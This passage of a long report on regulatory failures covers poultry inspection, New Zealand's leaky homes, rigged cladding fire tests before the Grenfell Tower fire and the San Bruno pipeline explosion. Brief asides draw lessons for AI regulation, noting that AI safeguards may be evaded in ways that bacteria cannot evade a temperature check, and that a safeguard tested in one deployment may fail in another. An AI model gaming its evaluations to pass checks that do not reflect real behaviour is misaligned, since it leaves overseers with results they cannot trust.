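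Daily checking also differs greatly between cooking plants and raw poultry plants. A cooking plant can record the temperature of every batch, and the relation between temperature and the death of bacteria does not change from day to day. A raw poultry plant may slaughter a million birds in a week, and the government may sample only one of them. Cooking has a further advantage that a log-reduction target for AI safeguards would lack, because bacteria do not adapt to evade the temperature check.

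Measurements taken in the factory are also more closely tied to illness for cooked turkey than for raw chicken. Cooked turkey is ready to eat when it leaves the factory, so killing the bacteria there removes most of the danger. Bacteria can still get onto the meat after cooking, which is why FSIS tests ready-to-eat products for Salmonella and Listeria. With raw chicken, the amount of illness depends on how many bacteria are present, what kind they are, and how people handle and cook the meat in millions of kitchens that no inspector visits.

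The manager of a cooking plant usually knows how to respond when something goes wrong. If the chart shows that an oven ran five degrees too cool on Tuesday afternoon, the manager can hold that batch and cook it again. From a positive test, the manager of a raw poultry plant learns only that one bird had Salmonella on it several days ago and picked it up somewhere between the hatchery and the chiller.

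## New Zealand's building code and the leaky homes

In the 1990s and early 2000s, New Zealand builders put up tens of thousands of homes that let in rain and then rotted. The national building code required homes to keep rain out but let builders choose how, and councils or private inspectors had approved these homes under it. A temperature chart shows the same day that a batch of turkey was undercooked, but a badly designed wall may take years to show damage, and in the meantime the industry keeps building walls like it.

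### From by-laws to outcomes

Until the late 1980s, council by-laws prescribed how houses in New Zealand had to be built. Councils amended national standards, so the rules differed between towns. Inspectors, many of them retired builders, checked the work. In *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, Easton (2010) judges that builders made mistakes under this system but that the industry learned from them and corrected its methods.

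Builders had complained about heavy-handed rules since at least the late 1970s. After a long official review, Parliament passed the Building Act 1991, and a national code took effect on 1 January 1993. The economist Brent Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to raise economic performance by making room for innovation and efficiency in construction. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes at about the same time, but kept more of their old prescriptive rules.

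The Act also ended the councils' monopoly on approving plans and inspecting work by letting builders hire private certifiers instead. The minister in charge, a former builder, Graham Lee, considered this the most important part of the reform. Private certification gave certifiers a commercial reason to be quick and agreeable, but it can't fully explain the leaks, because councils approved leaking buildings too.

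Clause E2 of the code deals with rain. The Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Building Code Clause E2* summarises the version now in force, which requires buildings to provide "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of ..." in order to prevent "undue dampness or damage". Easton summarises the builder's durability obligation as "the structure must last 50 years, the cladding 15 years".

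The durability requirement has a threshold, but nobody can observe whether it has been met until the 15 or 50 years have passed. The moisture requirement has no threshold, and it gave an official reviewing plans in 1996 no quantity to measure or test to run when deciding whether a wall would resist rain adequately.

### Two ways to comply

A builder could avoid this problem by following an "acceptable solution", New Zealand's term for an accepted method. Most of these published documents were the old prescriptive standards renamed, so a cautious builder could build much as before.

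A design that didn't follow the published documents was called an alternative solution. The council or certifier had to compare it with those documents, consider tests and expert opinion, and decide on reasonable grounds whether it would meet the code. If there was doubt or a dispute, a council could ask for a ruling from the Building Industry Authority, the national body that oversaw the system.

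An architect writing in the trade magazine Building Today recalls that E2/AS1, the acceptable solution for rain, originally dealt only nominally with three types of wall cladding and hardly at all with windows. The drafters assumed that architects would use their own skill to design everything else to meet the outcomes in the code. So when new claddings became fashionable, officials had to judge them case by case.

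The new system moved difficult decisions to people less able to make them. Committees of technical experts and community representatives used to write the standards, mostly by making small changes to rules that builders had used for years. Under the new system, individual council officers and certifiers had to assess unfamiliar technology and decide how much risk the public should accept. Mumford (2011), who worked as a government adviser, compares the two groups in *Best Practice Regulation* and concludes that the officers and certifiers lacked the expertise to do this.

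### How the walls failed

From the mid-1990s, buyers in the big cities wanted Mediterranean-style houses, with balconies, terraces and no eaves. The style allowed a larger house on a small, expensive plot. Builders covered the timber frame with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, known as monolithic cladding. They often fixed it straight to the frame, without the drainage cavity that would have let water run out.

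New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and much of its heavy rain comes with strong wind, which drives the water into cracks and joints. The houses had no eaves, so more rain reached the walls. Any water that got through a poorly sealed joint stayed behind the cladding, next to the timber.

From 1995 that timber was often untreated, because a change to the national timber treatment standard allowed builders to frame houses in untreated radiata pine. Builders had traditionally used treated timber to keep out wood-boring insects, but Easton notes that the treatment also helped protect the wood from water, so untreated frames rotted sooner when they got wet.

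Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that different people made these changes at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed a feature that had kept conventional houses dry or slowed the damage when water got in. Someone assessing a new cladding might reasonably assume that the frame behind it could tolerate some damp, while someone assessing untreated timber might assume that the wall would keep it dry. Zuccollo and Hensen found that people based these decisions on expectation rather than evidence, and that even those who warned about individual changes did not foresee the combined effect.

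Bad workmanship made the problem worse. Builders left out flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints, or fitted them wrongly. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, reports that councils granted building consents based on deficient documents and that officials certified some buildings before inspections were complete. The builders agreed that proper flashings and drainage would have added little to the cost of a house.

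### Ten years without a count

On 18 February 2002, more than nine years after the code took effect, the Building Industry Authority appointed three people to find out whether new buildings were leaking. The Authority said it was responding to complaints from industry organisations and to media stories (Building Industry Authority, 2002). It had no figures of its own showing a problem. When the group reported at the end of August, the Authority's chief executive called its work the first substantial analysis of leaky buildings (Scoop, *Leaky Building Weathertightness Report Released*).

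The minister responsible, George Hawkins, later demanded to know why the Authority had not told him about the leaks until 30 April 2002, five weeks after it had publicly announced the inquiry. Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report* carries his reply to the chairman's apology, in which he accepted that anything the Authority could have told him sooner would have been anecdotal.

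The damage was hard to see because it was inside the walls, and people who found it often kept quiet. According to an excerpt from the inquiry's report in the NZ Herald, owners worried about the value of their homes, while builders and others feared having to pay for repairs. A builder who opened one rotten wall might also blame a faulty joint and replace it, with no reason to suspect the whole design.

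In 1987 the government abolished the Building Performance Guarantee Corporation, a state body that had protected buyers of new houses. Easton thinks the corporation could have identified the problem earlier. This is plausible, since a body that pays for repairs receives claims involving many builders and might have connected these cases. The commission that designed the new regime had proposed something similar, but the government did not adopt it.

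Inspectors could have found the leaks with a much smaller sample than rare failures require. If one in ten homes of a particular design already had wet framing, an inspector who opened the walls of 30 such homes, chosen at random, would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one with the problem. A modest programme of checks on houses three or four years old could have revealed the problem in the 1990s, although it could not have helped the people already living in them.

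Some of the damage took far longer to appear. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses built in Mount Albert, Auckland, around 2000. Private inspectors acting for the council had passed it. In 2024 it turned out to have defective flashings, no drainage cavities and decay so bad that residents had to stay away from parts of the structure. One unit had sold for NZ$850,000, and the next sale was for about NZ$420,000. The law bars claims over building work after ten years, so the owners had lost their right to sue long before anyone identified the defects.

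### Homes affected and the cost

The most thorough estimate comes from the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which the government hired in 2009. It estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 were leaking. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes, which would cost NZ$11.3 billion to fix in 2008 prices, including legal and other transaction costs. Mosley cites building experts who put the total at NZ$23 billion for 89,000 homes, and Easton mentions estimates as high as NZ$33 billion for 110,000. All three totals come to between NZ$258,000 and NZ$300,000 per home, so they differ almost entirely because of how many homes they count as leaking. More than 15 years after the code took effect, the highest estimates of the number of leaking homes were still four or five times the lowest.

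The central estimate averages about 2,500 failing homes and some NZ$660 million in costs per year of construction. The true figures varied from year to year, but these averages show roughly how much each year of delay in spotting the problem cost.

Layton objects to treating the NZ$11.3 billion as the cost of the 1991 reform. He converts it to 1991 prices, which gives NZ$5.6 billion, and discounts it at 8% a year because owners would pay for repairs over almost three decades. That leaves NZ$1.9 billion. He then subtracts the cost of failures that he assumes would have happened under the old rules, removes sales tax, and adds 10% for buildings other than homes. The result is NZ$1.43 billion, or about 1.8% of the NZ$77.44 billion of construction between 1993 and 2005. If the reform raised building productivity by more than 1.8%, New Zealand might have benefited overall.

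This calculation overstates the case for the reform, because Layton discounts the repairs but not the construction. If construction was spread evenly over those years, discounting both in the same way raises the break-even gain to about 3.5%. The calculation also leaves out illness and distress, as he acknowledges, and he has no measurement of the productivity gain. Still, he shows that a large repair bill does not by itself prove that the old rules were better.

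### Did the standard fail, or its enforcement?

Defenders of the code argue that there was nothing wrong with the standard and that officials approved buildings they should have rejected. The architect in Building Today writes that "not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code." He is right as a matter of law, and Mumford agrees that buildings damaged by leaks did not meet the code.

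There is good evidence that enforcement failed. An inspector does not need a definition of "adequate" to notice a missing flashing, or to finish an inspection before a certificate is issued. But a leaking house breaks a rule against leaks by definition, so such breaches, however many there were, tell us little about whether an official could have recognised a bad design before it was built. For the new claddings, officials had neither a detailed acceptable solution nor a test, so stricter enforcement would have required someone to write one or the other first.

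The American political scientist Peter May emphasized accountability in *Performance-based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). A regime that drops prescribed steps can no longer hold people to them, so it has to hold people to results, and New Zealand's did this poorly. The government inquiry had reached a similar conclusion in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), which found that a large site could have more than 50 subcontractors and that responsibility for the whole job was often unclear. When owners sued, most of the blame fell on the building inspector.

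Accountability was weak even though someone was legally responsible. Under joint and several liability, an owner could recover the entire loss from any one of the parties at fault. Many builders and developers traded through companies that no longer existed when the leaks appeared, so councils were left to pay. Councils had carried this liability throughout the 1990s and still approved the houses. The threat of having to pay did little to improve decisions when claims came years later and the people who had built the house could avoid paying altogether.

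Mumford sees the 1991 regime as an experiment that nobody monitored. Any new way of regulating is partly a guess about how people will behave, and this one also encouraged builders to try new technology. The government therefore needed to track how the new materials performed in real houses and change its approvals accordingly. Mumford found no formal risk assessment of monolithic cladding and no robust monitoring system. He admits that he applies his criteria with hindsight, and thinks a reviewer in the mid-1990s would probably have praised the regime's flexibility. But that reviewer would also have had reason to worry about the lack of feedback and the officials' skills.

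May's work supports Mumford on this point. Layton quotes May's opinion that the leaks would also have arisen under the old rules, but "very likely would have been identified and addressed before becoming a crisis". May noted that moisture problems with new materials had also occurred in British Columbia and the United States, under quite different rules. These cases are good evidence that the leaks would have arisen anyway, but weaker evidence that they would have been addressed in time, since British Columbia's leaking apartment blocks also became a crisis.

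It is also hard to blame outcome-based regulation alone for the leaky homes. A change to a written technical standard, the kind of document the old system relied on, allowed builders to use untreated timber.

On balance, the lack of feedback best explains why a run of bad designs became a national disaster. Weak accountability partly explains the lack of feedback, because the people who knew about leaks had reasons to hide them and those who would have to pay usually did not know. Poor enforcement let many individual houses through, but better inspectors working to the same vague clause would still have needed evidence about the new walls. Nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed, and the inquiry left open whether more rigorous oversight under the same law would have caught the problem earlier. It did find that the Building Industry Authority had too little power, saying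 that it "needs teeth and needs to show them occasionally" (quoted by Laxon in the New Zealand Herald).

### Repairs from 2004

The Building Act 2004 kept the outcomes but added more checks. It introduced licensing for building practitioners and reserved some work for licence holders. Councils that grant consents must now be accredited by a body that assesses their technical competence, resources and procedures. Private organisations could still apply to grant consents, but by 2011 none had registered, and 69 councils were doing all of this work.

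Accreditation is a management-based check, and it cannot show whether the houses that a council approved five years ago are dry.

The acceptable solutions became much more detailed, and builders now leave a drainage cavity behind the type of cladding that had trapped water. *E2 External Moisture*, on building.govt.nz, describes E2/AS1 as widely used for weathertight design. For ordinary houses, this brings back much of the certainty of the old prescriptive rules. The architect in Building Today dislikes the change and complains that councils now prefer a "cookbook approach". He may be right that this discourages better designs, but officials who follow the detailed solutions no longer have to guess what "adequate" means.

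These changes have not stopped the leaks. BRANZ (2020), the country's building research organisation, reports that several studies found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old. In a related BRANZ study, *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction*, people in the industry blamed how the industry as a whole operates. That study collected opinions and cannot show how common leaks are. Those opinions are consistent with the government's 2009 review, however, which found that many designers thought the builder was responsible for meeting the code, while many builders thought the council was.

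### Liability and self-certification in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, the cabinet decided to replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability, under which each party pays only for its own share of the fault. Suppose a court finds that a leak cost an owner NZ$300,000 and holds the builder 70% responsible, the designer 10% and the council 20%. If the builder's company has dissolved, the owner can currently recover the full sum from the council. Under the new rule, she would receive NZ$90,000 from the designer and the council together and would have to find the other NZ$210,000 elsewhere.

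The New Zealand Government's *Building Amendment Bill* would fill this gap with compulsory insurance. Designers would need professional indemnity cover. Residential jobs worth NZ$100,000 or more would need a home warranty if they require a consent and include work reserved for licensed practitioners. The government could suspend either requirement for up to two years at a time if insurers withdrew from the market or cover became too expensive. The bill would also let councils transfer their consent work to private bodies.

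Parliament gave the bill its first reading on 2 July 2026, and public submissions closed on 15 November. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the governing coalition then failed to win a majority in the general election. The prime minister needs the support of a centrist party to stay in office. The liability reform could survive a change of government. RNZ (2025) reported that the opposition Labour Party broadly supported it but wanted protection for buyers to prevent another leaky homes saga.

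Since 7 September 2026, the law has allowed plumbers and drainlayers with a special endorsement to certify that their own work complies with a building consent, without a council inspection. The scheme covers only certain types of job, and endorsed tradespeople may not certify work that they did not supervise on site. building.govt.nz's *How endorsed plumbers and drainlayers self-certify* explains that the tradesperson, not the council, is then liable for the work. But a faulty drain can stay hidden for a long time, and a sole trader may have retired by the time it fails.

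In the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), the minister for building also promised that, if re-elected, his party would require councils to accept statements from qualified experts as evidence that a commercial building complies, provided the statements meet set requirements. He praised councils in the same speech for completing 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days. This figure measures only speed, so a council could meet the target without finding any of the defective flashings in the buildings it inspects.

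Home warranties could supply some of the feedback that was missing in the 1990s. A warranty provider that keeps paying claims on the same type of wall has a reason to charge more to cover it or to refuse cover, and a regulator could see from the provider's claims records which designs fail. Regulations would set the criteria for registering providers and could require them to share those records. The minimum cover would last one year for defective work and ten years for structural defects. A leak in the twelfth year would not fall within either period, although the code requires cladding to last 15 years.

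## England's cladding fire tests before the Grenfell Tower fire

New Zealand's officials had no test for a new kind of wall when they approved the leaky homes, but England had a fire test. A laboratory built a section of wall at least eight metres high and lit a fire at its base. Manufacturers still sold combustible insulation for tall buildings by citing passes that did not apply to the walls their customers were building. One manufacturer had reinforced its test wall at the height where the laboratory measured the temperature.

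In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a fire in one flat spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block in west London with combustible panels and insulation on its walls. It killed 72 people. Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024) calls it the worst residential fire in the UK since the Second World War. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, describes how those materials came to be used.

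### From one sentence of law to three routes

The Building Regulations 1985 replaced 306 pages of rules with 25 pages of required outcomes. Requirement B4(1) came to state that external walls "shall adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account the building's height, use and position. Ministers removed the word "adequately" in the early 1990s and restored it in 1999. The builder and the building control officer, who checks the work for a council or a private firm, had to judge for themselves what "adequately" meant for a particular wall.

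The government's guidance, Approved Document B, set out ways to meet the requirement. Builders did not have to follow it, but those who did could cite this in court as evidence that they had obeyed the law. Many in the industry treated the guidance as the law itself, and the Inquiry concluded that it had become "a de facto prescriptive code".

From 2007 the guidance offered two routes to compliance for buildings with a floor 18 metres or more above the ground. The first limited the materials that could be used. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", which laboratories test by heating a small sample in a furnace. The outer surface had to reach a British rating called Class 0 or its European alternative, class B. Class 0 relied on two small-scale tests meant mainly for room linings, and an official who had worked on the guidance could not explain to the Inquiry why it applied to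 the outside of buildings. In one of the tests, the aluminium skin of a panel could shield a plastic core from the flame, so the result might not show that the core would burn.

The second route was a large-scale test of the whole wall, and the industry added a third. Under the Building Control Alliance's *Use of Combustible Cladding Materials on Residential Buildings* (2014), a client could submit a "desktop study" by an accredited testing body if no fire test data existed for a particular wall. NHBC, the country's largest private building control body, listed four ways to comply in *Acceptability of common wall constructions containing combustible materials in high rise buildings* (2016).

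The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC, 2018) pointed out that "desktop study" had two meanings. One was an analysis of whether a builder could swap one product for another, which had to be based on existing fire test results. The other was an engineer's opinion on the fire safety of a whole building.

### The large-scale test

The British Standard BS 8414 describes how to run the test, and a separate document, BR 135, sets the pass criteria. Before the fire, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, was the only UK laboratory accredited to run the test.

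The company paying for the test chooses the wall to be tested. The wall has two sections, each at least 8 metres high, that meet at a right angle. The main section has an opening 2 metres square at its base, where technicians burn a stack of softwood to imitate flames coming out of the window of a burning flat. The stack is designed to release 4,500 megajoules of heat in total, at a peak rate of 3 megawatts.

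Temperature sensors sit 2.5 metres and 5 metres above the opening. Some of the upper sensors are just outside the wall and others are inside its thicker combustible layers. Timing starts once a lower sensor has read at least 200°C for 30 seconds. The wall fails if, within the next 15 minutes, any upper sensor shows a rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds. The technicians put the fire out after 30 minutes and watch the wall for up to 30 more. If flames rise above the rig, the technicians stop the test early, and the wall cannot pass under the 2013 edition of BR 135.

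These criteria are far more precise than "adequately", but a wall that meets them may not be safe. Schulz et al. (2020) object that the test wall has no windows or vents, that the criteria place no limit on burning debris, and that the temperature limit applies only for the first 15 minutes. ABI (2018), a study from the insurers' trade association, questioned whether the test walls represented the walls that builders install. The thesis *Development of a Fire Safety Assessment Test for External Cladding Systems* compiled a database of BS 8414 tests and found that some of the walls used construction methods that nobody uses on real buildings.

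A company needed only one successful test and could try again after a failure. If small differences in assembly gave a wall a 30% chance of passing each test, a company that paid for three tests would have a 66% chance of passing at least once. It could then show customers the pass without mentioning any failures.

### Kingspan's changed foam

Kingspan made K15, a combustible foam insulation that could never meet the limits on materials. In May 2005, BRE tested a wall with K15 behind non-combustible cement-based boards, and the wall appeared to meet the criteria. Kingspan's staff told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that builders would never install such boards. The company had chosen the boards to represent all non-combustible cladding and hoped that BRE would write a report extending the result to all of it, but BRE refused. By January 2008, a Kingspan project leader was telling his managers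 that BRE was "adamant that approval only applies to what is tested".

By then Kingspan was selling a different foam under the same name. In 2006 it had changed the foam's chemistry and perforated its foil facing, although the foil's manufacturer had warned that gases could escape through the holes and burn. In 2007 and 2008, four test walls containing the new foam all failed. The project leader described the first test as a "raging inferno", and BRE stopped it early because the laboratory might have caught fire.

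Kingspan kept using the 2005 test to sell the new foam, and withdrew the test report only in October 2020. Its managers told the Inquiry that BS 8414 tests a whole wall, so other components might have caused the failures. The test does cover a whole wall, but by the same reasoning Kingspan could not credit the 2005 pass to K15.

### The Celotex rig

Celotex, a rival manufacturer, wanted a share of this market. Its plastic foam could not meet the limits on materials either, so the company had to rely on large-scale testing, which Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* calls a "backdoor route".

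In November 2013, a Celotex employee, Jonathan Roper, estimated how likely several possible test walls were to pass. He gave a wall with aluminium composite panels, the type later used on Grenfell Tower, less than a 50% chance, even with improved barriers against fire in the cavity. He gave a wall with panels of limited combustibility an 80% chance, and one with cement-based boards like Kingspan's a 90% chance. He also warned a senior colleague that selling the foam honestly, for use only in the wall that had passed, would require "a complete re-education of the market".

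Celotex chose the 80% option. On 14 February 2014, flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes, and the wall failed.

For a second test on 2 May, Celotex increased the thickness of most of the outer panels from 8 to 12 millimetres. It also added 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the height of the upper sensors and at the top of the rig, and covered them with thinner panels to keep the surface fairly even. This time the wall passed. BRE used the upper sensors' readings to assess how fire would spread up a building, and Celotex had strengthened the wall where BRE would take those readings.

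BRE's report did not mention the magnesium oxide boards, although the Inquiry concluded that the BRE officer in charge of the test had known about them. Celotex asked BRE to remove a photograph that showed the boards, but BRE left it in, and neither of the two colleagues who checked the report noticed the discrepancy.

### One pass, many walls

Kingspan and Celotex each presented a fire test result for one wall as a property of their insulation. Arconic, which made the outer panels on Grenfell Tower, did something similar with a European rating based on small-scale tests.

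| Product | What the evidence covered | How the company sold it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingspan K15 | One masonry-backed wall with cement-based boards and the old foam | As suitable for buildings over 18 metres, including steel-framed ones |
| Celotex RS5000 | One wall with undisclosed magnesium oxide boards | As "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height" |
| Arconic Reynobond 55 PE | A class B rating for panels fixed with rivets | As class B however the builder fixed the panels |

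A test result for one wall may not hold for another because the parts of a wall affect one another in a fire. The outer panel may keep flames out of the cavity or melt and let them in. Barriers inside the cavity may or may not swell in time to close it, and the insulation may add fuel. Roper predicted that a standard aluminium composite panel would melt and let fire reach the foam, so a test that the foam passed behind cement board was little evidence that a wall with those panels would pass. Developers face a similar problem when they test an AI safeguard in one deployment and rely on it in another.

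The way a builder fixed the panels also affected how they burned. Arconic sold a riveted version and one folded into trays, called cassettes, which hung from slots. From early 2005 it had data showing that the cassettes burned far more dangerously than the riveted panels. In December 2014 a French laboratory put the riveted panels in class C and the cassettes in class E, while British guidance called for class B or Class 0 at this height. Arconic did not tell the body that certified the panels in Britain about these test results.

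A desktop study could in principle soundly extend a test result to an untested wall. An engineer could estimate how much each component matters from tests of many walls, including some that failed, but not from a single passed test.

### What the certifiers and BRE failed to do

Most architects and inspectors did not understand BS 8414, so they relied on certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body, issued one for Kingspan's K15 foam in October 2008. An early draft limited the foam to buildings with no storey above 18 metres. Kingspan persuaded the BBA to drop the limit and to print that "the product" met the BR 135 criteria, although these apply only to whole walls. Readers with taller buildings were to ask the certificate holder, Kingspan, for advice, and Kingspan almost always told them that K15 was suitable.

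Two months later, the BBA proposed adding that the test had covered only one specific construction on a masonry wall. Kingspan's technical manager forwarded the proposal to colleagues and told them, "Let the file gather dust, guys."

Local Authority Building Control, which represents council inspectors, also certified both foams, using wording the manufacturers had suggested. The national accreditation service, UKAS, was supposed to supervise the certifiers, but it relied heavily on them to be candid, and its only sanctions were suspending or withdrawing accreditation. NHBC did not want to upset its customers by revealing how much combustible insulation was on tall buildings.

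BRE depended commercially on the manufacturers whose walls it tested, and its staff advised them on how to pass. In 2001 it ran a large-scale test on a wall with aluminium composite panels that had the same type of core as those later used on Grenfell Tower. It did not make clear to the government how dangerously the panels had behaved. By February 2016 officials knew that some in the industry feared builders were routinely using such panels on tall buildings in breach of B4, but they did not change the guidance.

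### Was the standard at fault?

Kingspan points out that it did not make the aluminium composite panels, which the Inquiry's first report, in 2019, named as the principal reason for the fire's rapid spread. The panels were the most dangerous material on the tower, and their BBA certificate said that they "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Their acceptance did not depend on a rigged large-scale test, so the limits on materials failed too.

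Defenders of the outcome-based standard can argue, as defenders of New Zealand's standard did, that the walls did not meet it. The first report found that they did not comply with B4(1). On this view, the law was sound and the guidance and testing were at fault.

In 1985, officials rewrote the definition of Class 0 and dropped the requirement to test a surface together with the material behind it. Kingspan later used the new wording to justify testing only the foil from its boards. In 2006, officials also removed a warning that combustible cladding might be dangerous even if its surface met the limits.

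The reply is the same as for New Zealand. A word like "adequately" needs guidance or a test behind it, so the guidance and tests were part of the standard in practice. The Inquiry also describes how the 1985 reform weakened them. A manufacturer whose product failed a test could now look for another way to show compliance, so officials saw less need to keep the tests up to date. In 1986, 31 years before the Grenfell Tower fire, H. L. Malhotra, a veteran of the government's Fire Research Station, predicted that the consequences of the more flexible system might take "another 2 or 3 decades" to appear.

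The reply is right that the law cannot be judged apart from its tests, but it does not show that prescriptive rules would have worked better. Class 0 dates from 1965, well before the reform, and any system that relies on test data from manufacturers can fail if they lie about it.

### The ban and the new regulator

After the fire, the government allowed inspectors to accept only two kinds of evidence, which NHBC's *Government issues advice to building control bodies* describes as clear proof of a material's classification and BS 8414 results relevant to the proposed wall.

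In December 2018 the government went further and banned combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres up. International Fire and Safety Journal's *Grenfell's legacy* lists hospitals, care homes and student accommodation among the other buildings covered. Apart from exempt items such as seals and window frames, every material must meet European class A1 (non-combustible) or A2 (limited combustibility). The government expected the ban to cost developers and owners about £29 million a year.

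For these buildings, a company can no longer use a BS 8414 pass to justify combustible insulation. The ban may exclude some walls that would have been safe, but a material's class depends much less on the rest of the wall, so the test result requires less extrapolation. The ban still relies on the manufacturer selling the product that the laboratory tested, which Kingspan did not do.

The ban did not remove combustible cladding from existing towers. The Building Safety Act 2022 requires those responsible for occupied residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high to assess the risks of fire spread and structural failure and take all reasonable steps to control them. They must also write a safety case report with the argument and evidence that they are managing these risks. This management-based rule focuses on a particular building instead of a product. But a safety case can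 still rest on unreliable evidence. An owner writing one in 2015 could have cited BRE's report on the Celotex wall and the BBA's certificate for K15 in good faith.

The Act also created the Building Safety Regulator and put it in charge of building control for these towers, so developers can no longer choose a private inspector. They need the regulator's approval before they start work, and it is supposed to decide on a new tower within 12 weeks. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee reported in December 2025 that approvals were taking far longer, which also delayed the replacement of dangerous cladding. The committee found that applicants were often unsure how the regulator expected them to show that a design complied. The regulator was originally part of the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety agency, but the government moved it into a separate body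 in January 2026.

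## Gas pipelines: integrity management and the San Bruno explosion

Since 2004, American companies that operate gas transmission pipelines, which carry gas over long distances at high pressure, have had to run "integrity management" programmes wherever a rupture could hurt many people. The companies are responsible for finding and controlling the risks, as the people who run tall buildings in England now are. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) had such a programme for its Line 132, and government inspectors had audited it twice. On 9 September 2010 the line exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes.

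PG&E's database wrongly described a badly welded pipe as seamless, so the company checked it for corrosion but not for bad welds. Neither audit caught the mistake. Unlike in the Celotex case, nobody had rigged a test.

### How integrity management works

The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), introduced the gas rule after instructions from Congress and a series of accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it does not regulate. NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) describes what an operator must do.

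The operator starts by finding its "high consequence areas", where a rupture would do the most harm. One permitted method is to draw a circle around each point on the line, with a radius of

*r* = 0.69 *d* √*p*,

where *r* is in feet, *d* is the pipe's diameter in inches and *p* is its maximum operating pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). For a 30-inch pipe at 400 psi, like the one in San Bruno, the radius is 414 feet. If the circle contains enough homes, or a place such as a school or hospital, the rule applies to that stretch of pipe. It covers about 7% of the country's 300,000 miles of gas transmission pipeline.

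The operator must then consider nine threats to each stretch. External corrosion, internal corrosion and stress corrosion cracking get worse with time. Manufacturing defects, construction defects and faulty equipment count as "stable" because they are assumed not to grow. Operating mistakes, damage from other people's digging, and bad weather or ground movement can happen at any time.

Next, the operator ranks its pipes by risk. Most of the companies that the NTSB interviewed use a points system, which in simplified form is

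risk = *C* × Σ *w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to 9.

Here *L*ᵢ is a score for how likely threat *i* is to cause a failure, *w*ᵢ is the weight the company gives that threat, and *C* is a score for the consequences. Companies set the weights from past failures and their engineers' judgement, and usually weight external corrosion and digging damage heavily. Suppose corrosion has a weight of 0.4 and manufacturing defects 0.05, and each threat scores up to 10. The worst possible manufacturing score then adds 0.5 to the sum, the same as a rise in the corrosion score from 2 to 3.25.

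The company uses the ranking to decide which pipes to inspect first and the list of threats to decide how to inspect them. It mainly uses three inspection methods.

| Method | What the operator does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| In-line inspection | Sends a device with sensors through the pipe | Each type of sensor finds only some defects, and many old pipes have bends or valves that block the device |
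| Pressure test | Takes the line out of service, fills it with water and raises the pressure well above the normal level | Finds only defects bad enough to fail during the test |
| Direct assessment | Surveys the line from above ground, then digs at selected spots | Detects only corrosion, and leaves most of the pipe unexamined |

The operator has to repair serious defects within a set time and take other precautions, such as installing shut-off valves or training staff. It must inspect each stretch of pipeline again within seven years. It also has to measure how well its programme is working.

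PHMSA and the NTSB called this regime performance-based, reasoning that an operator knows its own system best. As the Transportation Research Board committee pointed out, it is a management-based rule, and it sets no limit on leaks or ruptures. Laws that require AI developers to write and follow a safety framework are also management-based.

### The pipe in San Bruno

In 1956, PG&E relocated part of Line 132 and laid the pipe that later failed. One of the pipe's lengthwise seams had a weld flaw that was visible at the time. The flaw grew over the next 54 years. On the evening of the accident, poorly planned electrical work at a terminal in Milpitas raised the pressure, and the seam gave way. The explosion threw a 28-foot section of pipe, weighing about 3,000 pounds, 100 feet from the crater. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

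PG&E's database listed this part of the line as seamless pipe, which cannot have a bad seam. The company had also found cracks in welded seams before but left them out of its risk assessment. In 2009, the year before the explosion, it inspected the segment by direct assessment, which cannot detect a bad weld, and it did not dig where the pipe later burst.

A pressure test would probably have exposed the flaw. California began requiring such tests for new pipelines in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970, but both exempted existing lines. The federal exemption let a company keep running an old line at the highest pressure it had reached in the five years before the rule. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to PHMSA notes that a test of Line 132 under the ordinary rule would have reached 600 psi, one and a half times its maximum operating pressure. More than half of the country's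 onshore gas transmission mileage dated from before the 1970 rule, and PHMSA did not know how much of it relied on the exemption.

The integrity management rule could have made up for this gap, but it let operators treat manufacturing defects as stable, and skip inspecting for them, as long as the pressure did not exceed its highest level in the preceding five years. PG&E raised the pressure to 400 psi in 2003 and again in 2008 to set that five-year maximum. A PG&E director acknowledged at a hearing that this let the company keep treating manufacturing defects as stable and keep using only direct assessment for corrosion. A PHMSA official testified that the rule was never meant to be used to avoid an inspection.

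The assumption behind this part of the rule was also unsound. Research from 2004 and 2007 supported treating manufacturing defects as stable only in pipes that had passed a pressure test at at least 1.25 times their maximum operating pressure, which would have been 500 psi for Line 132.

San Bruno therefore does not clearly favour either prescriptive or flexible rules. A prescriptive rule requiring every pipe to be tested at a set pressure would probably have prevented the explosion, but the government had exempted old pipes from its testing rule. The flexible rule failed partly because PG&E's data were wrong and partly because the company used the flexibility to avoid looking for bad welds. A company that assumed the worst about pipes of uncertain origin, as the rule was meant to ensure, might well have found the flaw. The exemption made the company's judgement matter far more, because there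 was no earlier pressure test to rely on.

### Two audits and a score in the nineties

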